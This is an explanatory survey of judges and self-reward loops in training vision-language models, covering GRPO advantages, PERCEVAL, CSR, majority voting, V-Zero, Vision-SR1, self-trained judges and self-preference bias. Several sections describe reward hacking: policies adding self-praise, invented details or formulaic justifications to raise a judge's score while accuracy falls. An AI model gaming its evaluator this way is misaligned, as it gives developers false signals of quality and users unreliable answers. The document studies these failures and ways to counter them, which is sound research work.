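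These additions get past the judge because it can't check them. The reference answer probably doesn't mention the gap between two fields, so a judge without the image has no reason to reject "15px", and the number makes the answer look thorough. A judge that sees the image could do better, but even strong multimodal judges miss many planted errors when they score a single answer. A policy could also learn to support a false claim with a coherent explanation, since the untrained judges that Park and colleagues tested were worse at rejecting visual errors when the reasoning still sounded plausible.

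The training method can turn a small preference of the judge into a strong signal. Like GRPO, the algorithm that Sarch and colleagues used gives each answer an advantage, which determines how strongly training makes it more or less probable:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for answer $i$, and the mean and standard deviation are over all answers to the same question. Suppose the policy describes the toy train eight times. Seven descriptions score 7, and one that contains self-praise scores 8. Its advantage is roughly 2.5, and the others' are about −0.4. The advantages would be the same if it had scored 10 and the others 4, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the gap. When the answers are otherwise equal, one undeserved point therefore affects training as much as a large difference in quality would.

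Sarch and colleagues responded by rewriting the judge's instructions. The judge must now give a score of 1 to any answer that contains a remark addressed to the judge or a claim about the answer's own correctness or completeness. It must also deduct points for padding and unnatural language. In the example, the self-praising description would get a 1 and an advantage of about −2.5, so training would quickly make such remarks rare.

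The researchers say that these instructions were enough to overcome reward hacking. That is plausible for self-praise, which a judge can recognise from the text alone. Invented measurements are harder to catch because the judge can't distinguish a false colour code from a true one, though it may penalise them as needless detail. A count of false details before and after the change would be better evidence than the absence of obvious self-praise.

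Such rules also cover only the tricks that developers have found, and they can penalise harmless sentences. An answer that says "I'm fairly sure there are four cars" makes a claim about its own correctness, so a strict judge might give it a 1. Other parts of the training offered little protection. The length penalty applies only to answers within 2,048 tokens of the maximum length, and padded captions are far shorter than that. Sarch and colleagues had also removed the usual penalty for drifting from the original model, so that training could change the model more freely.

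### Penalising the false claim

A single score for a whole answer doesn't identify which part was wrong. If a description of the train got only the number of cars wrong, a low score would make the policy less likely to produce the correct words too. In *Improving Vision-language Models with Perception-centric Process Reward Models*, Min, Zhou and colleagues (2026) instead used PERCEVAL, a process reward model, which checks the steps of a response and not only the outcome. PERCEVAL compares each claim about the image with the image itself, then either reports that the response is correct or lists the exact words that are false.

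To train PERCEVAL, the researchers collected responses from Qwen2.5-VL models, mostly to questions about finding small objects in large images. A strong closed model, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, marked the visual errors in these responses, and the researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL to reproduce that analysis.

The policy's main reward still comes from a rule that checks the final answer. PERCEVAL only adjusts the advantage of the tokens it flags:

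$$A'_{i,t} = A_i - \alpha\, m_{i,t}\, |A_i|$$

Here $A_i$ is the advantage of response $i$, and $m_{i,t}$ is 1 if token $t$ belongs to a flagged claim and 0 otherwise. $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty, and Min and colleagues chose 0.1. Suppose a question asks whether the train stands in a park, and a response mentions "six red cars", which is flagged, before correctly answering yes. If the response's advantage is 1, the flagged words get an advantage of 0.9 and the rest keep 1. If the final answer is wrong and the advantage is −1, the flagged words get −1.1.

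The penalty is therefore mild. In a response with a positive advantage, training still makes the false claim more probable, though slightly less than it does the other words. Even with $\alpha = 1$, the flagged words would get an advantage of 0, so training would not make them less probable. If all the responses to a question get the same reward, every advantage is 0 and PERCEVAL has no effect. For example, a policy that always answers "yes" correctly but miscounts the cars would learn nothing from that question.

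Min and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL policies with 3 and 7 billion parameters, using plain GRPO and GRPO with PERCEVAL. These are the scores on eight benchmarks:

| Benchmark | 3B, GRPO | 3B, with PERCEVAL | 7B, GRPO | 7B, with PERCEVAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V* (small objects) | 80.1 | 83.3 | 84.3 | 86.4 |
| BLINK (basic perception) | 49.1 | 48.8 | 53.6 | 54.5 |
| MMStar (general) | 55.3 | 55.8 | 62.0 | 63.8 |
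| MME-RealWorld-Lite (practical images) | 46.8 | 47.6 | 49.5 | 50.0 |
| RealWorldQA (everyday scenes) | 62.1 | 64.9 | 66.4 | 67.4 |
| MathVision (mathematics) | 23.4 | 26.3 | 28.0 | 30.9 |
| MathVista (mathematics) | 65.1 | 65.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 |
| ChartQA (charts) | 83.3 | 86.5 | 85.2 | 84.4 |

PERCEVAL improved results on seven of the eight benchmarks at each model size. This evidence is more independent than LLaVA-Critic's, because the benchmark questions have known answers and a GPT model only helped to match differently worded answers. Mathematics results improved even though the researchers applied PERCEVAL only to perception questions during training.

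The gains are small, however. On V*, which has 191 images, they amount to six questions for the 3B policy and four for the 7B one. Plain GRPO had already raised the 3B policy from 60.7 to 80.1. The researchers also compared penalty strengths on four of these benchmarks, so the results favour the setting they chose. With $\alpha = 0.3$, the 3B policy did worse than with plain GRPO on three of the four. They explain that a strong penalty also suppresses the harmless words in a flagged phrase. The paper gives two ChartQA scores for the 3B policy with $\alpha = 0.1$, 86.5 and 85.0, so differences of about a point mean little.

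### Does PERCEVAL resist reward hacking?

Min and colleagues argue that PERCEVAL is harder to exploit than a judge that gives a single score. During training, the share of the policy's responses that PERCEVAL flagged fell at first and then levelled off. They reason that the share would have kept falling if the policy were learning to deceive the judge, and conclude that the policy really improved, without significant reward hacking.

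The curve can't show this, because it only counts what PERCEVAL flags. Suppose 40 of 100 responses contain a false claim early in training and PERCEVAL flags 30 of them. Later it flags only 15. Perhaps only 20 responses now contain a false claim, and PERCEVAL still catches three quarters of them. Or perhaps 40 still do, and the policy has learned to phrase its errors in ways that PERCEVAL misses. The curve looks the same in both cases. A plateau doesn't distinguish them either, since either change can level off. To tell the two cases apart, people or a different model would have to check the same responses for false claims.

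The design gives a better reason to expect resistance to hacking, because fooling PERCEVAL would bring the policy little benefit. The policy is rewarded for getting the final answer right, and avoiding a flag changes the advantage of a few words by only 10%. The higher benchmark scores are also evidence against severe hacking, although they don't show that the claims leading up to the answers are true. A policy could avoid flags by making fewer or vaguer claims, such as "a small train with red cars", and still answer correctly.

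This protection depends on having an answer key. A caption has no final answer to check, so PERCEVAL's adjustment has no advantage to act on unless another judge supplies one. That judge could be tricked in the same ways as the one in Vero.

PERCEVAL can also correct a policy's responses without training it. Min and colleagues cut off a response just before the first flagged claim, let the policy continue from there, and repeated this up to a set number of times. With a limit of 16, the 3B policy scored 89.5 on V*, compared with 85.9 when they took the most common of 16 answers. Since the policy's weights don't change, it can't learn to exploit the judge. But the process stops when PERCEVAL flags nothing more, so an error it can't detect remains in the response.

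## Training a model on its own judgements

In a self-reward loop, a model learns from its own judgements. LLaVA-Critic tested a simple version in which a copy of LLaVA-OneVision that had not been trained as a judge scored LLaVA-OneVision's responses. This produced most of the improvement that the trained judge did. Such loops are attractive because they need neither human preferences nor a stronger model. The danger is that a model that wrongly counts six cars on a toy train when it describes an image will count six again when it judges the description.

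The loops differ in what supplies the signal, and all of them still take something from outside the model:

| Source of the signal | What training rewards | What still comes from outside |
|---|---|---|
| The model's confidence and a similarity score | Responses that the model finds probable and that match the image | Images, questions and a separate similarity model |
| Agreement among the model's answers | The most common answer | Images, usually questions, and a program that reads final answers |
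| The model's own description of the image | Descriptions that let the model answer without the image | Images, questions and correct answers |
| Agreement and the model's own grades | Common answers, adjusted by the grades | Images, questions and grading instructions |
| Errors that the model plants itself | Verdicts that prefer the undamaged response | Images, questions and instructions for making the errors |

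### Confidence and image similarity

Zhou, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrated Self-Rewarding Vision Language Models*, built an early loop for VLMs. A model can find "a small train with six red cars" highly probable without attending to the photo, so they combined its confidence with a measure of how well the text fits the image. Their method, CSR, scores each sentence $s$ as

$$R(s) = \lambda R_I(s) + (1-\lambda) R_T(s)$$

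Here $R_T$ is the probability that the model gives to the whole sentence, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between $R_T$ and $R_I$. $R_I$ comes from CLIP, a separate model that turns images and texts into lists of numbers and compares them. CLIPScore is also based on CLIP.

The policy, LLaVA-1.5, writes several candidate sentences at a time, and the program continues from those with the highest and lowest scores. It then adds up the sentence scores of each finished response, and DPO trains the policy on the best and worst responses. Zhou and colleagues ran three rounds on the same 13,000 or so prompts. The table gives average scores over their benchmarks, converted to a 100-point scale:

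| Signal | 7B policy | 13B policy |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 66.61 | 68.08 |
| Confidence only | 68.46 | 68.12 |
| Similarity only | 67.49 | 69.23 |
| Both | 72.39 | 71.95 |

At both sizes, the gain from combining the two scores was more than twice the sum of their separate gains. Perhaps each score limits the other's weakness, since confidence alone favours safe, generic sentences and similarity alone favours sentences that mention many visible objects.

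Zhou and colleagues also had LLaVA-1.5 grade its own responses from written instructions, without CLIP. With self-grading, the share of the 7B policy's captions that mentioned an object missing from the image fell from 48.8% to 24.0%, compared with 21.0% for CSR. Self-grading alone achieved most of CSR's reduction at 7B, but only a little over half at 13B. CSR's advantage was larger on conversation. It raised the 7B policy's LLaVA-in-the-Wild score from 63.4 to 71.1, while self-grading lowered it to 61.2.

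CLIP is a weak check on details. In Zhang and colleagues' test with altered captions, CLIPScore hardly correlated with the experts' grades, so it probably gives "four red cars" and "six red cars" almost the same score. Zhou and colleagues also chose a CLIP model whose vision encoder matches the policy's, so both models may miss the same things.

### Majority voting

A model can also reward itself without scoring the quality of its answers. Wei, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Post-Training for Multi-Modal LLM Reasoning via GRPO*, had Qwen2.5-VL-7B answer each question several times. In their method, MM-UPT, a program extracts the final answers, counts them and treats the most common one as correct. Responses that give this answer receive a reward of 1 and the others receive 0. GRPO then trains the model on these rewards.

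As with a judge's repeated verdicts, voting on a model's answers helps only when the right answer is already the most likely one. Suppose a model answers a question nine times, and its wrong answers are all the same. The majority is right 73% of the time if each answer has a 60% chance of being right, but only 27% of the time if each has a 40% chance.

Wei and colleagues trained on three sets of mathematics questions with the answers hidden. The table gives average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks, where the untrained model scored 49.5%. In self-judged DPO, the model grades its own responses and trains on the resulting pairs.

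| Training questions | Majority vote | Self-judged DPO | GRPO with the answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry3K | 51.2 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
| GeoQA | 52.0 | 50.3 | 51.7 |
| MMR1 | 53.2 | 50.5 | 53.2 |

Training on majority-vote labels matched training on the answer key on one set, beat it slightly on another and fell two points short on the third. The training method mattered as much as the labels. When Wei and colleagues fine-tuned the model to copy its own majority answers instead of using GRPO, its average score rose by at most half a point.

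Majority voting suits these questions because they have short answers that a program can match. It can't be applied directly to descriptions, since eight descriptions of the toy train will probably all be worded differently. The method needs no reference answers, but it still depends on human work because people wrote and selected the questions.

### Writing the questions too

Wei and colleagues also had the model write new questions from the training images alone. Training on these questions gave averages between 52.2% and 52.7%, about as good as with the original questions. Another version used labels, because the model also saw the original question and its answer as an example.

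Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *V-Zero*, trained the question writer as well. They made two copies of Qwen2.5-VL, a Questioner and a Solver, and gave them about 4,000 images, mostly of geometry, charts and maps. The Questioner writes a question with four options and immediately picks an answer. The Solver reasons through the question ten times, and its most common answer becomes the label. If $c$ is the share of the ten votes for that answer, the Questioner's reward is

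$$r = \begin{cases} \min(c,\,1-c) & \text{if its quick answer matches the label} \\ 0.5\,c & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A question earns no reward if all the answers agree. It can earn 0.5 if the Solver's ten reasoned answers split evenly, or if all ten contradict the quick answer. Wang and colleagues argue that this rewards hard but valid questions, but it can also reward ambiguous ones. If two options are equally defensible, the Solver's reasoned answers may split five to five, and the question then earns the maximum reward whenever the quick answer matches the label.

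The Solver then trains on questions where the most common answer has between 30% and 80% of the votes. The lower limit is loose, because with ten votes and four options the most common answer always has at least three votes.

After two rounds, the 7B Solver's average on six benchmarks rose from 49.9 to 51.9. GRPO on the same image collection with human questions and answers reached 50.8. The 3B model gained less than a point. Training the Questioner was important, because with a frozen Questioner the Solver's average on general visual questions fell from the untrained model's 59.3 to 58.7. Part of the reason may be formatting, as only 65% of the untrained Questioner's output was valid, compared with over 99% after one round.

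### Vision-SR1 and its answer key

A vote checks only the final answer, which the model may reach without looking closely at the image. Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-SR1*, therefore reward the model's description of the image too. Training uses two passes:

1. The model sees the image and question. It writes a description, then its reasoning and an answer. A program compares the answer with the correct one.
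2. The same model sees the question and its own description, but not the image, and answers again. If this answer is correct, the description earns a reward.

Both passes use the answer key. In the second, the reward is

$$r_{\text{visual}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } f(c,q) = a^* \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $f(c,q)$ is the model's answer from description $c$ and question $q$, and $a^*$ is the correct answer from the dataset. All of the roughly 47,000 training questions need such an answer. Li and colleagues call the method self-rewarding because the model tests its own descriptions, which spares them from labelling descriptions or running a second model as judge. It is not a way to train without ground truth.

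The test measures whether a description is sufficient to answer one question, not whether it is true. For "how many cars does the train have?", the description "four red cars beside a lighthouse" would earn the full reward despite the invented lighthouse. A description could also earn the reward by stating the answer outright, or because the model guessed correctly in the second pass.

Li and colleagues compared the method with GRPO that rewards only the final answer, on the same questions. These are averages over seven benchmarks:

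| Model | Before training | Answer reward only | With the description reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 35.5 | 47.1 | 48.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 41.5 | 50.7 | 52.2 |
| MiMo-VL-7B | 44.4 | 46.0 | 49.5 |

For the Qwen models, most of the gain comes from ordinary training on the answer key, and the description reward adds less than two points. It adds more for MiMo-VL, but almost half of that comes from one benchmark on judging numbers and quantities.

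The evidence that the descriptions themselves improved is weak. Li and colleagues counted how often a model produced the right answer but a description from which Gemini 2.5 Flash could not reach it. For the 3B model, the figures listed for seven benchmarks average 9.1% without the description reward and 8.4% with it. For the 7B model, the listed figures average 8.7% both with and without the reward, although the paper reports a small drop from 10.1% to 9.8%.

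### Answer frequency and a frozen judge

Majority voting discards whatever the model could say about the quality of its own reasoning. Yet LLaVA-Critic-R1 did better than a vote when it selected among 128 of its own answers. Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Judge Themselves*, combine the two signals in a loop without an answer key. Their method has four steps:

1. The policy answers each question eight times. The base reward $r_i$ of response $i$ is the share of the eight that give the same final answer.
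2. A judge gives each response a grade $s_i$ from 0 to 1. Correctness counts for 50%, the quality of the reasoning for 30% and the use of the image for 20%. The judge is a copy of the model from before training, and its weights stay frozen.
3. A function $g$ turns the grade into a multiplier near 1, and the reward becomes $R_i = r_i \cdot g(s_i)$. A response in the wrong format loses a further 0.5.
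4. The program converts the eight rewards into advantages by comparing them with one another, and GRPO updates the policy.

The multiplier is

$$g(s) = 1 + \lambda_+ u - \lambda_- v, \qquad u = \frac{1}{1 + e^{(t_h - s)/\tau_h}}, \qquad v = \frac{1}{1 + e^{(s - t_l)/\tau_l}}$$

As the grade approaches the upper threshold $t_h$, $u$ grows and raises the reward, while $v$ grows and reduces the reward as the grade falls towards the lower threshold $t_l$. The two values of $\tau$ determine how gradual these changes are. Because $u$ and $v$ stay between 0 and 1, $g$ stays between $1-\lambda_-$ and $1+\lambda_+$. Wu and colleagues wanted this limit to keep an erratic grade from dominating the update.

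Suppose the question is how many cars the toy train has, and five of the eight responses say six while three correctly say four. Suppose also that the judge multiplies the rewards of responses it likes by 1.4 and of those it dislikes by 0.6. These are the rewards per response:

| Rule | "Six" (wrong, five responses) | "Four" (right, three responses) |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 1 | 0 |
| Answer frequency | 0.625 | 0.375 |
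| Frequency with a judge that notices the error | 0.375 | 0.525 |
| Frequency with a judge that shares the error | 0.875 | 0.225 |

When the most common answer is a wrong count of six cars, majority voting rewards only that answer. Frequency-based scoring still favours it but gives the right answer some reward. A judge that counts correctly gives the right answer the higher reward, while a judge that also counts six increases the wrong answer's lead. The judge and the policy began as the same model, so they could plausibly make the same error.

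The multipliers in this example are much stronger than those Wu and colleagues report. They set both values of $\lambda$ to 0.2, the thresholds to 0.95 and 0.40, and both values of $\tau$ to 1. This makes $g$ about 0.94 for a grade of 0 and 1.03 for a grade of 1. The wrong responses would then keep a reward of at least 0.58, while the right ones could reach at most 0.39. In a group of eight, a judge with this little influence can break a tie between two equally common answers or separate responses that share an answer, but it can't overturn a majority.

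For step 4, the advantage is

$$A_i = \alpha R_i - \log \sum_{j=1}^{8} e^{\alpha R_j}$$

with $\alpha = 1$. Taking $e^{A_i}$ gives eight weights that add up to 1. In the example, the three right responses together have a weight of 41% if the judge notices the error and 24% if it shares it, compared with their 37.5% share of the responses. Unlike in standard GRPO, the gap between the two answers keeps its size.

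Wu and colleagues argue that the policy will come to spread its probability over the responses according to these weights instead of settling on one answer. The formula doesn't guarantee this, because a policy would get the highest average advantage by always giving the response with the highest weight.

### What the judge adds

Wu and colleagues tested the parts of the method on MathVision and DynaMath, two mathematics benchmarks, with Qwen2.5-VL-7B as the model. The figures are percentages:

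| Training signal | MathVision | DynaMath | Average | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0 | 20.3 | 22.65 | – |
| Majority vote | 27.5 | 21.4 | 24.45 | +1.8 |
| Answer frequency | 25.2 | 20.5 | 22.85 | +0.2 |
| Judge's raw score | 27.3 | 21.1 | 24.20 | +1.6 |
| Majority vote and judge | 28.4 | 22.7 | 25.55 | +2.9 |
| Frequency and judge | 30.1 | 23.7 | 26.90 | +4.3 |
| Full method | 30.9 | 24.2 | 27.55 | +4.9 |

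Frequency alone is almost useless, but it works better than the majority vote once the judge adjusts it. The group normalization in the last row adds little. Its 0.8-point gain on MathVision is two or three of the test's 304 problems, while the full method gains about 18 problems over the untrained model.

A multiplier between 0.94 and 1.03 makes a puzzlingly large difference. This may be because the judge matters most when all eight answers agree. Frequency and majority voting then give every response the same reward, so only the judge can favour the better reasoning. The actual settings may also have differed from the published ones.

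The ablation figures match those from the runs on Geometry3K, the training set on which the method did best. The comparison with supervised GRPO, which uses the correct answers, covers all three training sets and five benchmarks. The untrained model averaged 34.6.

| Training questions | Majority vote | Full method | Supervised GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry3K | 35.4 | 37.9 | 37.7 |
| GeoQA | 36.0 | 37.0 | 37.5 |
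| MMR1 | 36.1 | 37.0 | 37.7 |

The full method beats supervised GRPO with only one training set, Geometry3K. Its lead is 0.2 points and comes entirely from the MathVision and DynaMath benchmarks. With the other two training sets, supervised GRPO is ahead on every benchmark. Still, the full method achieves at least three quarters of the supervised gain without using correct answers, and takes about 1.4 times the training time.

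Majority voting looks weaker here than in Wei and colleagues' experiments, where it matched supervised GRPO on MMR1. The two teams used partly different benchmarks and separate training code, so it remains uncertain how well voting works compared with an answer key.

Wu and colleagues also checked how often the judge and the vote chose the same answer on a batch of Geometry3K questions. Before training, they agreed on 41.2% of the questions, and the vote was right on 36.3% and the judge on 40.2%. After training, they agreed on 73.8%, and the vote was right on 48.6% and the judge on 50.3%. The researchers see this as the two signals reinforcing each other. But after training, both could be right on at most 48.6% of the questions, so they agreed on a wrong answer for at least 25%, and the judge can't correct the vote on those questions.

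In one of the paper's failure cases, the corners of a quadrilateral divide the sides of a 9-foot square in the ratio 1:2. Its area is 45 square feet, because each of its sides is the hypotenuse of a right triangle with legs of 3 and 6 feet. The model subtracts 3 from 9, takes 6 as the side length and answers 36, and it still answers 36 after training. Wu and colleagues attribute such cases to a judge that grades the common wrong answer fairly highly.

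### Training the judge itself

A frozen judge can't raise its standards as the policy improves, which Wu and colleagues acknowledge as a limit of their method. Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations*, trained the judge instead. They started with Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, an open VLM from Meta, and about 100,000 prompts with images. Each round has three stages:

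1. The model creates pairs of a better and a worse response.
2. The current judge compares each pair several times in both orders and writes out its reasoning. The program keeps reasoning that led to the expected verdict, and only for pairs that the judge got right in both orders.
3. Fine-tuning teaches the judge to reproduce the reasoning and verdicts that remain.

The quality labels come from how the model makes the pairs. For open-ended requests, it writes two responses and then alters details in one of them, such as numbers, colours or positions. The researchers assume that the unaltered response is better, even though it may also contain errors. For questions with short answers, the model answers 16 times. The most common answer becomes the better response if it appears at least five times, and a randomly chosen different answer becomes the worse one.

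A judge could detect some of the planted errors without looking at the image. In the paper's example, the original response describes modern downtown skyscrapers, while the damaged one describes a quiet suburb of colonial buildings whose brick "facades absorb the evening moonlight".

As the judge improved, it agreed with more of the labels, and the share of data that survived the second stage rose from 19% to 43%. These are its accuracies before training and after four rounds:

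| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| VL-RewardBench, general | 29.7% | 50.3% |
| VL-RewardBench, hallucination | 30.4% | 51.4% |
| VL-RewardBench, reasoning | 54.9% | 59.6% |
| VL-RewardBench, average | 38.3% | 53.8% |
| Multimodal RewardBench, general | 59.0% | 59.1% |
| Multimodal RewardBench, knowledge | 50.6% | 55.6% |
| Multimodal RewardBench, reasoning | 51.7% | 53.1% |
| Multimodal RewardBench, safety | 31.7% | 32.9% |
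| Multimodal RewardBench, short visual questions | 56.5% | 68.9% |
| Multimodal RewardBench, average | 49.9% | 53.9% |

The paper's abstract says the judge's score on VL-RewardBench rose from 0.38 to 0.51, but its results give the final score as 0.538. Both final scores are close to the 50% expected from guessing. VL-RewardBench's filter kept pairs that mislead small models, so some of the improvement may have come from the judge no longer being misled by these pairs, without learning to recognise the better response. The judge matched Claude 3.5 Sonnet on this benchmark (53.8% against 53.6%) but remained 18 points behind it on Multimodal RewardBench. The 12-point gain on short visual questions is the clearest sign that the judge learned something useful.

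Safety hardly improved, and Lin and colleagues point out that they never asked the model to produce biased or toxic responses for the training pairs. This method trains a judge only on the kinds of error its developers thought to plant. The result for general requests was flat overall, but accuracy at identifying the more correct response rose from 54% to 64% on VisIT-Bench and fell from 58% to 52% on NoCaps, a set of captioned images showing a wide variety of objects. The researchers suspect that their training images were not varied enough.

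Lin and colleagues also tried replacing the majority answers with the datasets' correct answers. The majority answers produced a better judge, by an average of 8.6% on VL-RewardBench's reasoning pairs and 9.5% on short visual questions. One reason is that the judge agreed with more of the majority answers, which left more training data. With equal amounts of data, the advantage shrank but remained. They suggest that a judge can pick the correct answer for bad reasons, such as style, but this can happen with majority answers too.

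Human labels still influenced training indirectly, because Lin and colleagues decided when to stop by watching scores on the two benchmarks, whose labels come largely from people. The scores fluctuated between rounds, so the reported gain depends on the stopping point. The VL-RewardBench average was 52.1% after the second round, 48.8% after the third and 53.8% after the fourth.

A self-trained judge that scores higher on benchmarks may not be more useful. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a judge that learns from altered responses to the same image, without human preferences. Training adjusts only a small output layer on a frozen VLM. For a 2-billion-parameter model, that layer has 2,048 parameters. The largest version, with 32 billion parameters, matched or beat GPT-4o on three benchmarks. But a judge's benchmark rank did not predict its rank at choosing the best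 of several responses. The only supervision that improved the judge in use came from lightweight automatic checks on the policy's own responses.

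## How self-reward loops go wrong and what corrects them

The main worry about self-reward loops is that training amplifies whatever is wrong with the judge. The argument has three premises:

- The judge has preferences unrelated to quality.
- Training moves the policy towards those preferences.
- Nothing outside the loop corrects the policy.

If all three hold, the reward keeps rising while response quality stalls or falls. For example, a model that slightly prefers confident endings could raise its own grades by writing more of them, even if it still describes the four-car toy train as having six cars.

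### Self-preference and quality

A model may rate its own captions above another model's because it is biased or because its captions are better. Many earlier studies had a model compare its own output with another model's, which can't separate these explanations. Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) tried to separate them in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* by having many models judge the same captions. Twelve VLMs (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ten open models) each wrote a one-sentence caption for each of 4,500 images. Every model then scored all 54,000 captions twice, once with human-written reference captions and once without.

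The analysis has three steps:

1. Average the scores that each judge gave to each writer's captions. This produces a table with a row for each writer and a column for each judge.
2. Standardise each column by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. This removes differences in strictness, which were large: on a scale from 0 to 1, DeepSeek-VL2's scores averaged 0.819 and Molmo's 0.490.
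3. Standardise each row in the same way. A good writer gets high scores from every judge, so this step removes differences in quality.

If $z_{ij}$ is judge $j$'s score for writer $i$ after the second step, the final score is

$$\tilde{\phi}_{ij} = \frac{z_{ij} - \bar{z}_i}{s_i}$$

where $\bar{z}_i$ and $s_i$ are the average and standard deviation of row $i$. The entries with $i = j$ measure self-preference. A positive value means that a model rates its own captions higher than the twelve judges do on average, after allowing for its strictness.

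All twelve values were positive, both with and without references. If there were no self-preference and each sign were an independent coin flip, twelve positive values would have a chance of about 1 in 4,000. These are some of them:

| Judge | With references | Without references |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-8B | 3.02 | 3.03 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.64 | 1.84 |
| Molmo-7B | 2.62 | 0.86 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 2.36 | 1.26 |
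| DeepSeek-VL2 | 1.33 | 2.00 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 1.19 | 1.83 |
| GPT-4o | 0.55 | 1.08 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.49 | 1.12 |

References don't consistently reduce self-preference. Self-preference values were lower with references for the last four judges in the table and higher for Gemini, Molmo and LLaVA-1.5.

The values measure how unusual a judge's opinion of its own captions is, but not how large the preference is. If eleven judges give a writer the same score and the writer gives itself a higher one, the value is 3.32, the maximum with twelve judges, whether the difference is a hundredth of a point or a third. InternVL's 3.02 could therefore reflect a small preference. One extreme judge can also distort a row. LLaVA-1.5 rated Qwen2.5-VL's captions so low that it widened the spread of that row and lowered Qwen2.5-VL's self-preference value, which rises from 0.49 to 0.93 without LLaVA-1.5.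 Self-preference probably remains after correcting for quality, but it may be small in points.

"Quality" in this analysis is also just the average rating from the twelve judges, since no people graded these captions. Any style that all twelve rate highly therefore counts as quality, and if one judge correctly detects something the others miss, the difference in its rating counts as bias.

Some of the examples may not involve a preference. Gemini 2.5 Pro mistook wood in a photo for beehives and added a beekeeper who wasn't there. It then gave this caption a perfect score, although most other judges scored it below their usual level. LLaVA-1.5 mistook rice crispy balls for marshmallows and gave its caption 0.932. Each model may have made the same visual mistake when writing the caption and when judging it. A self-reward loop would reinforce the false claim in either case, but the remedy depends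 on the cause. Rewording a caption could hide a familiar style from the judge, but it wouldn't correct a repeated visual mistake.

Koyama and colleagues also found preferences between related models. Four of the twelve models build on Qwen language models: Qwen2.5-VL, Molmo, Eagle2 and LLaVA-OneVision. When these four judged one another, 9 of the 12 values were positive, the second-highest count among the 495 possible groups of four. That is notable because each row averages zero and a model's own entry is positive, so the other entries must average below zero. LLaVA-1.5 favoured its successors LLaVA-NeXT (1.40) and LLaVA-OneVision (1.30), which inherited parts of its training pipeline. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2 also strongly favoured each other, but outsiders can't tell why because OpenAI hasn't disclosed how it trained GPT-4o.

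All this concerns one-sentence captions. Self-preference could be stronger in longer answers because they show more of a model's style, but they also contain more claims on which judges can reasonably disagree.

### Rising reward and falling accuracy

The clearest evidence that training exploits a judge's weaknesses comes from text-only work. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open language model, on grade-school mathematics problems without showing it the answers. The model solved each problem six times, then read each solution with the question "Is the answer correct?" The reward was the logarithm of the probability it gave to "yes". The judge changed during training because it shared its weights with the policy.

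At first, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, and over six runs it stayed close to that of a version trained with the correct answers. When training continued far beyond this point, accuracy fell sharply while the reward kept rising. The solutions became formulaic, repeating the final answer many times or including empty justifications such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". These phrases closely resemble the self-praise in Vero's training. Rentschler and Roberts compare the judge's weakness to acquiescence bias, people's tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content.

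Self-preference can't fully explain the decline, because accuracy also peaked and then fell when the fixed judge was an unrelated model, either SmolLM3-3B or Gemma-3-4B. Any weakness in the judge that the policy can find by trial and error is enough to cause it.

The researchers then put the correct answer into the judge's prompt for a small share of the problems. Accuracy stayed stable when they did this for 10% of the problems and fell only slightly at 1%. The policy's prompt didn't show which problems these were, because only the judge's prompt contained the answer.

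It is surprising that one problem in a hundred should be enough, but a calculation with invented numbers suggests how it could be. Suppose the judge gives "yes" a probability of 0.95 for an ordinary solution and 0.99 for one with a persuasive phrase. Using the phrase then raises the reward by

$$\ln 0.99 - \ln 0.95 \approx 0.041$$

When the judge has the correct answer, it might give "yes" a probability of 0.99 for a right solution and 0.01 for a wrong one, a difference of about 4.6 in log-probability. The phrase gains about 4.1 in total across 99 ordinary problems, which is less than a wrong solution loses on the one problem where the judge has the answer. This depends on the logarithm, which makes the penalty for a confident rejection large, and on a training algorithm that preserves the size of the differences. Standard GRPO doesn't preserve it, so giving the judge the correct answer on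 1% of problems might not be enough with that algorithm.

The experiment used one policy and problems with whole-number answers, and a loop that learns to describe images may behave differently. The evidence about images is thinner and mixed. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (Jiang, 2026) cites a test of policies that answer questions about images, in which reward hacking reached 48.1% according to a much larger VLM. The survey also cites a fixed judge of computer screenshots that remained accurate on the policy trained against it. Such a judge may be harder to fool than one that grades descriptions, because a finished task is often visible on the screen.

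### Preference collapse without training

*Multimodal Evaluator Preference Collapse* (Liu, 2026) reports that feedback from a judge makes an agent settle on a single way of answering, and that this happens more with visual tasks than with text. The result appears to show that the amplification argument applies to multimodal models.

The experiment adjusted how often an agent, DeepSeek-chat, used each of 11 prompting strategies, such as working step by step or attending to spatial layout, without training a model. Each strategy had a weight that set how often the agent used it. In each round, the agent answered a task twice, once with a strategy drawn at random and once with the step-by-step strategy, and a judge chose between the two answers. The program multiplied the drawn strategy's weight by 1.08 if its answer won and by 0.96 if it lost, then rescaled all the weights to add up to 1.

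The main result comes from one run of 16 rounds with GPT-4o as the judge. Step-by-step reasoning ended with 48.4% of the weight, and three strategies meant for visual tasks ended with a combined 9.1%. But the visual tasks were written descriptions without images, so poor results from the visual strategies were to be expected.

Liu's index of collapse is the standard deviation of the strategy weights divided by their average. It is 0 when all strategies have equal weight and rises as the weight concentrates on a few. The index doesn't measure quality, and Liu acknowledges that a high value can reflect either deserved concentration or bias. For example, if step-by-step reasoning gives the best answers, a good judge should move most of the weight to it.

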